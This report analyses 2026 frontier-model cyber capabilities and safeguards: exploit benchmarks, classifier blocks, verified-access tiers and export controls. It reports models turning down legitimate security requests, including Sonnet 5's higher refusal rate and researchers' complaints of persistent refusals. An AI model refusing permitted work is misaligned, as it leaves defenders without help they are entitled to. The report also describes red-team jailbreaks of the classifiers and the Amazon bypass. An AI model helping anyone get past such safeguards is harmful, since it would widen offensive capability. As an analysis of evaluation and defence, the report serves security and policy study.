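Refusals could explain part of the CyberGym drop. Testers can switch off classifiers, but any refusals the model learned in training remain. In a separate test of coding agents, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 turned down more legitimate security requests than Sonnet 4.6 did. Anthropic doesn't say whether refusals affected the CyberGym result. If they did, the score understates the model's skill, as could any low cyber score from a model that has been through safety training.

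### Opus 5: flaw-finding caught up, exploit writing lagged

Opus 5 is the better test because Anthropic stated its training choice plainly and ran the model on more benchmarks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic said this choice was meant to make the model weaker at writing exploits.

The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. Anthropic ran all the tests with production safeguards off.

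| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any memory flaw (about 830 targets) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full hijack | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partway (250 runs) | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits (410 runs) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
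| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The table's OSS-Fuzz figure for Opus 4.8 is in doubt. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give 38.5% as the share of targets on which the model succeeded, and the table follows them. The Sonnet 5 system card gives 38.5% as the share on which it failed. If the Sonnet 5 card is right, flaw-finding improved from 61.5% to 79.4%, a much smaller increase than the table shows.

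Anthropic tested the models on about 830 targets, each an entry point into one of 228 open-source projects. Opus 5's 4 full exploits mean it fully hijacked about 0.5% of the targets, and Mythos 5's 13 mean it hijacked about 1.6%. These counts alone are weak evidence of a difference in skill, because two equally skilled models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty.

The Firefox test shows the gap more convincingly, with 131 working exploits for Opus 5 and 221 for Mythos 5. But the 250 runs did not cover 250 separate problems. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in this test used the same two bugs, and the newer models may also have relied on a few. The gap is smaller on ExploitBench, which covers 41 different flaws. Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 there and came close to it on average capabilities.

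The OSS-Fuzz results support Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all found something in 77% to 80% of the targets. But scores this close may mean that the remaining targets are too hard for all three models, and the test may no longer show which is better at finding flaws. The Firefox result is weaker evidence for Anthropic's view, because testers give the model a set of crashes at the start, and even a partial score reflects an early stage of exploitation.

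In the two months between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 and complete ExploitBench exploits rose from 2 to 99, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 for these tasks. Its largest general gains over Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding, computer use and long professional tasks. Exploit writing therefore rose steeply along with coding, though it stayed below the level of Mythos 5. In July, Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of Firefox runs, compared with about 71% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April largely because it could write exploits.

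### Opus 5 on simulated networks

AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. According to the findings reproduced in Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

Opus 5 also got furthest on "Doing Life", the range with basic defences, reaching step 22 of 23 in its single best attempt. Both Mythos models had stopped at step 21. But Opus 5 got through the later stages less consistently than the Mythos models and completed fewer steps on average. On "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, it captured three of the five flags in its best attempts. Its average was better than that of Mythos 5 but worse than that of Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed the range.

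AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks that an attacker has already entered. This is consistent with the lag in exploit writing, because a model can make substantial progress in AISI's ranges by using known weaknesses. Leaving out cyber training to weaken exploit writing may therefore do little to reduce a model's ability to carry out such intrusions.

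The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was wider on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios include defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of them, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic used only nine challenges, so a few hard ones could change the average considerably, but the result is a reason not to treat the two models as equals based on their performance on AISI's ranges.

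### Other explanations for the lag

Opus 5 may lag in exploit writing because Mythos 5 is slightly better in general, rather than because of the missing cyber training. Suppose again that an exploit takes 30 steps and that one mistake ruins it. Mythos 5's success rate of 88.4% in the Firefox test then corresponds to 99.6% reliability per step, and Opus 5's 52.4% corresponds to 97.9%. A difference of less than two percentage points per step would account for the whole gap. Mistakes matter less when finding flaws, since a model can make many wrong guesses and still find an input that crashes the program. A slightly weaker model could therefore match Mythos 5 at finding flaws and be much worse at exploiting them, even if both had received the same security training.

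General scores weaken this explanation but don't rule it out. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some. If the two are level at ordinary coding and long tasks, a gap that appears mainly in exploits suggests a cause specific to security. But Anthropic also says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-release version of the same model as Mythos 5. A small deficit like the one in the 30-step example could easily go unnoticed in ordinary coding scores.

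The test budget is a weaker explanation for why Opus 5 is behind Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Anthropic gave both models 300 turns and the benchmark's standard software. When that software prompted Opus 5 to continue after it stopped early, its average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 capabilities, and Mythos 5 was still ahead with the same prompting. ExploitGym limits time instead, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 there with two hours per task. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is the faster model, so the time limit may have made the gap look smaller than it would with an equal number of steps. A larger budget might raise both models' scores, but an unequal one doesn't explain why Opus 5 is behind.

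Reluctance probably had little effect on Opus 5's Firefox results, though it may have lowered Sonnet 5's CyberGym score. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's behavioural tests, and switching off the classifiers wouldn't change that tendency. But a model that objects to writing an exploit would usually refuse at the start, and Opus 5 got at least partway in 218 of 250 Firefox runs.

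The remaining possible explanations for Opus 5's weaker offensive skill are model size and the total amount of training. Thezvi attributes the weakness partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training, but also notes that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and contrasts it with the "big model" qualities of the Mythos class. A lower price suggests a smaller model but doesn't prove it, and Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training doesn't include the model's size or the computing power used. If larger models learn exploit skills more easily, Opus 5 might have lagged regardless of which training exercises Anthropic chose.

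### Opus 5.5 closed the gap

Two months later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which makes model size look less important. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as about as good as Fable 5.1 at most tasks, with running costs 40% below those of Opus 5. Its system card reports that it met or exceeded both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic published. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.1 only three weeks earlier, as a configuration of its most capable model. On these results, Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's most capable cyber model at release, though the company saw no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities.

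The next model in the cheaper Sonnet line supports the same conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic coding. It was also the first Sonnet with the cyber limits that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. The company says it scales safeguards to each model's abilities, so the stricter limits suggest that it now considered Sonnet capable enough to need them. If the cheaper models are smaller, as their prices suggest, then their size did not limit their cyber skill for long.

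Anthropic has said much less about how it trained Opus 5.5. In its Transparency Hub, a set of short model summaries, Anthropic (2026) writes that it trained the model on public online material, other datasets, user data and model-generated text, and then did substantial further training. It mentions neither security exercises nor a decision to leave them out, but its summaries of other models are just as general, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Anthropic also has not said whether it trained Mythos 5, the model compared with Opus 5, on attacks.

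| Model | What Anthropic has said about cyber training |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Tried to reduce cyber skills; no method given |
| Opus 4.8 | No statement with its training or cyber results |
| Sonnet 5 | No deliberate training on security tasks |
| Opus 5 | No deliberate training on security tasks |
| Mythos 5 | Has not said whether it trained the model on attacks |
| Opus 5.5 | General description only in its public summary |

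If Anthropic again left out cyber training, general improvement brought an Opus model to the level of Mythos 5.1 within two months, and the omission caused very little delay. If Anthropic added cyber training, the rise would suggest that it matters a great deal for exploits, and Opus 5 would look like a real case of restraint.

Opus 5.5 also refused harmful requests less often than Mythos 5.1, which could have raised its scores somewhat. Anthropic gave its models 61 cyber-related coding requests that break its usage policy, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. This difference might affect a few benchmark tasks, but it is unlikely to explain why Opus 5.5 matched or beat a stronger line of models on every test.

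Across these releases, leaving out cyber training did not keep offensive skill low. The models' ability to find flaws mostly rose with general coding ability, except in the CyberGym results for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. Their ability to write exploits rose later, then very fast. Leaving out cyber training may well have kept Opus 5 below Mythos 5, but Opus 5 still wrote a working exploit in half of its Firefox runs.

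### What the omission costs defenders

Defenders have reason to object even to partial success in limiting exploitation, because they use exploits to learn how serious a flaw is and which one to fix first. Checking and patching were already the bottleneck for Anthropic's partners, and a model that finds flaws as well as Mythos 5 but proves fewer of them dangerous adds to the backlog of unchecked reports. Professional testers lose more, because exploitation is a large part of what their clients pay for.

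The Opus 5 system card offers a reply to this objection, though Anthropic doesn't present it as one. Anthropic says it wants to give defenders an advantage over attackers, and argues that finding bugs in source code is a core part of building secure software, so it lets every Opus 5 user do that work with the model. Security staff affected by the remaining blocks can apply for exemptions for vulnerability research and bug bounty work, and companies can apply for exemptions for penetration testing.

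Anthropic can lift a block for a customer whose identity and purpose it has checked. This works well for finding flaws, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the available test, and a crash is often enough to show a maintainer that a memory flaw is real. It works less well for writing exploits, because lifting a block can't add a skill the model never learned. Opus 5 produced 131 working Firefox exploits where Mythos 5 produced 221, and an approved tester with every block removed would still need access to Mythos 5 to make up the difference.

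## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same weights under two sets of permissions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It released Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing and put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Both run on the same weights, so training can't explain any difference in what their users get. Fable 5 has classifiers that block most security work, and Anthropic switched those blocks off for the Mythos 5 partners.

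According to Anthropic's launch post, a million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output on either model, while Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much. The post also describes a planned third set of permissions, for biologists, that would remove Fable 5's biology blocks but keep its cyber blocks. Mythos 5 still has any tendency to refuse requests that the model learned in training, because that is part of the weights.

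### What happens to a cyber request

When a Fable 5 user asks for an exploit for a known browser flaw, the request goes through the same two-stage screening that Opus 5 has. A quick check first examines the model's internal activity, and a second language model reviews anything that check flags. Anthropic's system blocks Fable 5 from answering unless the screening clears the request.

The response to a flagged request depends on the product. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the newest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June, and show a notice naming the model that answered. That model is weaker than Fable 5 but can still give a decent answer. Developers whose programs call Fable 5 through Anthropic's standard interface receive a refusal with a category attached by default, though they can turn on automatic fallback or write their own.

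Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it expects widespread abuse to depend on them. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning browser flaws into exploits. On that benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 Fable 5 runs, after an average of 27 of the 300 available turns.

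Fable 5 thus often worked on the problem for a while before the block. Twenty-seven turns might be enough to read the patch and trigger the bug, which several public models can do for many of these flaws, but probably not to build a working exploit. Anthropic also tested Fable 5's cyber abilities in a mode that blocked flagged answers without falling back to Opus 4.8. According to the launch post, Fable 5 made no progress in that mode, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.

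### Mythos 5 compared with the fallback model

Anthropic published no table of cyber scores for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fire so consistently on such tests that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The best available comparison of the two configurations therefore uses Opus 4.8's scores in place of Fable 5's and compares them with Mythos 5's. The scores below come from the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

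| Test, safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox, working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any memory flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, at least some control over what the program writes | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym, known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

A user who falls back to Opus 4.8 loses little on CyberGym, where Opus 4.8 reproduced 93% as many known flaws as Mythos 5, but loses a great deal of exploit-writing ability. Mythos 5 produced ten times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and on ExploitBench it ran its own code by exploiting more than half of the 41 flaws.

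Anthropic's system cards give different scores for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz. The 61.5% figure supports the Sonnet 5 card, and it is more plausible than 38.5% because the weaker Sonnet 5 scored 54.5% on the same test.

Even these Opus 4.8 scores are higher than an ordinary Fable 5 user could get, because testers had switched off Opus 4.8's safeguards too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that those safeguards cut the share of known flaws that Opus 4.8 reproduces from nearly 80% to 1%. They presumably also apply to requests redirected from Fable 5. The ExploitBench score of 5.56 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well Fable 5 writes exploits for an ordinary user who doesn't try to get around the blocks.

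That estimate applies to June. Anthropic's rule is to send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, which in July became Opus 5. Its average ExploitBench score was almost twice that of Opus 4.8, though it is still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. If Anthropic followed its rule, both that gap and Opus 5's own blocks, which closely match Fable 5's, would limit the exploit capability available to the public after the switch.

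Mythos 5 partners had access to the full capabilities measured in the table. AISI tested early checkpoints and reported that Mythos 5 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI judged the model better at attacking small, weakly defended networks than any publicly available model it had tested.

### How the blocks held up under attack

The classifiers flagged nearly every run in which the model simply worked on a benchmark task. To test the classifiers against people trying to defeat them, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It made the tasks easy enough that Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 could usually complete them, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

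In one internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete a short task. With default safeguards in place, it succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Some of these tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic says it had not seen the attacker succeed with Fable 5 on more complex and realistic tasks.

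Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.8 directly, and it complied 57% of the time, so an attacker with a simple task had little reason to try to get past Fable 5's classifiers. For such tasks, releasing Fable 5 probably added very little to what the public could already do.

Outside testers found some weaknesses in the safeguards. The UK's AISI needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single offensive cyber questions, and about two more days to get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task some of the time. When Anthropic released the model, AISI was still testing and had not reliably gotten it to complete a long task. Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, worked mostly with a version of Opus 4.8 that had nearly the same safeguards, and got it to exploit a Firefox flaw. The firm took five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch safeguards.

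Anthropic also paid members of the public to look for weaknesses. They made about 100,000 attempts on a similarly protected Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, both among the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Real attackers may do better, because the contestants couldn't use heavily automated attacks.

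Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and AISI's results are roughly consistent with that. Classifiers this strong are a serious obstacle for most criminals, but a smaller one for a well-funded group that can spend weeks attacking them. Against such a group, Anthropic plans to detect the attempts and update the classifiers before anyone can use a jailbreak at scale.

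A failure of Fable 5's safeguards would also matter more than a failure of Opus 4.8's. Someone who fully defeated Opus 4.8's safeguards would have a model that wrote a working Firefox exploit in 8.8% of runs. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and its classifiers block capabilities without removing them, so someone who fully defeated its safeguards would have a model that wrote one in 88.4% of runs.

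### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the classifiers' safety margin with a scale that runs from clearly benign requests, through ambiguous ones such as searching for vulnerabilities, to clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers start blocking well inside the benign part, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them reaches requests that were probably harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

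At launch, Anthropic reported that the new safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. The 5% figure counts correct and mistaken flags together, so it is not a false-positive rate. It covers flags for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, as well as for security.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of every 100 sessions come from security staff, and the classifiers flag both of those and 2 of the other 98. The overall rate is 4%, which fits Anthropic's claim. But the security staff fall back every time, while someone using Fable 5 to write marketing copy might never see a notice.

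The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) says defenders may struggle to use Fable 5 to protect networks, just as hackers may struggle to use it to attack them. Fable 5 also costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a security team whose work mostly gets flagged has little reason to pay for it. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8, with verified access, for dual-use work.

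Anthropic defends this drawback by arguing that the alternative was no general release. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, called the handover of risky requests to Opus 4.8 "the core of why we have been able to release Fable". The argument is persuasive for the large majority of customers, who got a much better coding model two months after Anthropic had declined to sell a model of that class. It is less persuasive for defenders outside Glasswing, who still couldn't use the new model for the work where its advantage was greatest.

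Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions. Opus 5, and then Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, let every user search for vulnerabilities in source code. Both changes came after a dispute over this kind of work had taken Fable 5 off the market.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its order barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

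According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the skills that set Mythos 5 apart.

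If those tests are right, the Amazon result was weak evidence that Fable 5 had made attackers more capable. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government may have worried less about the particular flaws than about the prospect of more bypasses, since this one was found within three days. The order was also much broader than the problem. It took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing's defenders, who had permission to do this work, and Fable 5 away from people whose use of it had nothing to do with security. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban.

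Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to negotiate access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure can't be extended to techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

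Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Many customers buy the model mostly for this kind of work.

Within three weeks, the public went from using the model under its launch permissions to having no access, and then to using a stricter version. The model's skill stayed the same throughout. Anthropic could make these changes only because it kept the weights on its own servers. A benchmark score from June describes the model's skill just as well in July, but any description of what the public could do with Fable 5 has to include the date it applies to.

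Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

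The Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria, at least on Anthropic's evidence. The first criterion seems right for cases like this, because a bypass adds little danger if it yields only what anyone can already get from Haiku 4.5. But it also means that the same bypass would count as less severe whenever a rival released a stronger unrestricted model, even though Fable 5 had not improved.

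### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it had chosen. Security staff can now apply through the Cyber Verification Program. The program began as a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models, and in October Anthropic split it into three tiers and added the Mythos line. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October.

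| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; the highest-severity techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
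| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In June, the name "Mythos" meant that Anthropic had lifted the cyber blocks. Since October, an independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan has been able to use a Mythos model under Defense Access, but with exploit development still blocked, so the tier is now a better guide to what a user can do than the model's name.

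Anthropic asks for more evidence before granting broader permissions. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house red team, the staff who test its systems by attacking them, must document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's competence, for example through professional certificates or published research. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government.

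Applicants must also protect their accounts, since anyone who took over an approved account would gain its permissions. Defense Access requires users to log in with multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days, and stricter rules start on 15 December. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Organisations attest that they have these controls, which is cheaper than an inspection but leaves Anthropic partly dependent on their honesty.

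An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including the possibility that a government could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

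Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients, and its staff must run the model themselves and review what they deliver. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Otherwise, an approved firm could resell its permissions to people Anthropic had never checked. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose.

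The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access is the hardest to defend. Defense Access, the lower tier, covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, and Red Team Access covers writing exploits, but a working exploit is often the best confirmation. If Anthropic reads "validation" narrowly, defenders will keep running into blocks. A broad reading would give individuals, after a two-day review, some of the help Anthropic otherwise reserves for accredited teams. Anthropic warns that approved users may still face refusals and blocks on permitted work.

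The programme also requires Anthropic to keep users' data. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It does this because a classifier may miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests, but an analyst can recognise the attack later by reading the requests together. Anthropic says it doesn't train new models on this data, logs all human access to it and almost always deletes it after the 30 days.

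Many security teams handle secrets they would rather not leave with a supplier. Anthropic lets organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models join the programme without having their data stored, but only for internal use. It is also preparing a way for eligible customers to keep the records in cloud storage they control. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, people can't yet review the automated safety flags, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

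### The pause on general release

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay published that day.

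*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of development, and presents Anthropic's own measures as first, voluntary steps towards such rules.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

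In June, Anthropic treated strict classifiers and a weaker fallback model as enough protection to sell general access to Mythos-level weights. The November pause suggests that it no longer trusts this approach to keep up with its newest models, at least until the safeguards improve. The pause applies only to new releases, and existing public models remain on sale. The capabilities available to the public therefore stay roughly where they were, while those of the company's internal models can keep rising.

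## OpenAI's trusted access programme: more permissive models for verified users

OpenAI kept its main models publicly available through the first half of 2026 and used identity checks to decide who could do riskier security work with them. It launched this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February, the same day as the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April and May it added GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved users can use. Both refuse fewer security requests than the standard models, but OpenAI also trained them further, so their test scores combine the effects of fewer refusals and extra training.

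### GPT-5.3-Codex: direct training and a precautionary rating

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The post doesn't describe the training exercises or state whether OpenAI also trained the model to write exploits.

The results don't clearly show what effect this training had. The model solved 77.6% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 67.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, while its score on SWE-bench Pro, the software-repair test, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. Direct security training could explain this pattern, but so could the model's large gains in command-line work and operating a desktop computer, since both skills could help with security tasks.

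Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test, found GPT-5.3-Codex materially similar to the GPT-5.2 models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72% of the tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the general model GPT-5.2. Irregular ran the older models with different software, so the small differences mean little.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. A model counts as High if it removes an existing bottleneck to cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

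OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber capability without definitive evidence that it met either criterion for that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on three kinds of test, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, it matched GPT-5.2-Codex. This test gives a model many tries at each task, which may explain why it doesn't show the gain reported in the launch post. On CVE-Bench, where models attack web applications with known flaws, it scored 90%, up from 87%. The clearest change came on OpenAI's cyber ranges, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

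The ranges are a lenient test, because one success in 16 tries counts as a pass. They also lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, the kind of target covered by the first half of the High definition. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario in which it had to evade a network's detection software, and it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The High rating therefore reflects OpenAI's caution more than a measured jump in skill.

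### How the programme began

In February, anyone logged in to a paid account could use GPT-5.3-Codex for security work, subject to monitoring. Only people who often used it for what OpenAI calls high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, had to prove their identity to keep full access.

The monitoring used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity, then a second model to sort it by risk. According to *Cyber Safety*, a help page for users of OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and notified the user. Individuals could regain access by verifying their identity online, and companies could ask for trusted access for a whole team.

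OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples. The second stage caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. It caught 88.8% of the model's risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. These rates don't describe normal traffic, but they show why OpenAI wanted a way to exempt honest users.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). A smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further after the main training) for "additional cyber capabilities" and fewer restrictions.

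The main example of an added capability was reverse engineering, which means working out what compiled software does without its source code. "Added capability" could mean that GPT-5.4 lacked the skill, or that it had the skill but refused to use it. By May, approved users could do reverse engineering with ordinary GPT-5.5, so the newer model didn't need a special version for it.

### The three levels of GPT-5.5

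OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April and set out three levels of access on 7 May. The table follows OpenAI's description.

| Level | What it is for | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General use, including ordinary coding, with standard safeguards | Any customer |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Code review, ranking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, reverse engineering, checking patches | Defenders whom OpenAI has vetted and approved |
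| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, and controlled proof that a flaw is exploitable | A limited preview group that protects critical infrastructure, with stronger verification and closer account controls |

At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment, staying hidden in a network and attacks on other people's systems. It also requires protection against phishing. From 1 June, individuals who used the most capable and permissive models had to turn on stricter account security. Organisations could instead attest that their login system resists phishing.

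OpenAI published sample responses to show what each access level allows. In one example, the user asks for a working exploit to demonstrate a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. By default, GPT-5.5 either flags the chat, or declines and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on. Both answers come from GPT-5.5, so the difference is presumably due entirely to the user's access level.

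The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to plan a check limited to systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and runs it successfully on a practice server. The middle level allows an exploit in a controlled setting, and only the highest level helps to use one on a live target.

OpenAI chose these examples, and they don't show how often each level refuses. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level of GPT-5.5, completed 57.3% of a set of advanced requests of the kind it was meant for, such as building exploit chains. OpenAI also reported that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

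The live-website example also shows a limit of approving users. The user names a site but gives no evidence of owning it or having permission to attack it. OpenAI says widening access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Approving an account establishes who the user is much better than it establishes what they are targeting or whether they have permission.

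### Separating permission from skill

The May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less, was close to a pure change in permission. The full version, released on 22 June, was different. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes it as both more permissive and more capable, and gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
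| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in complex software and demonstrating them) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% |

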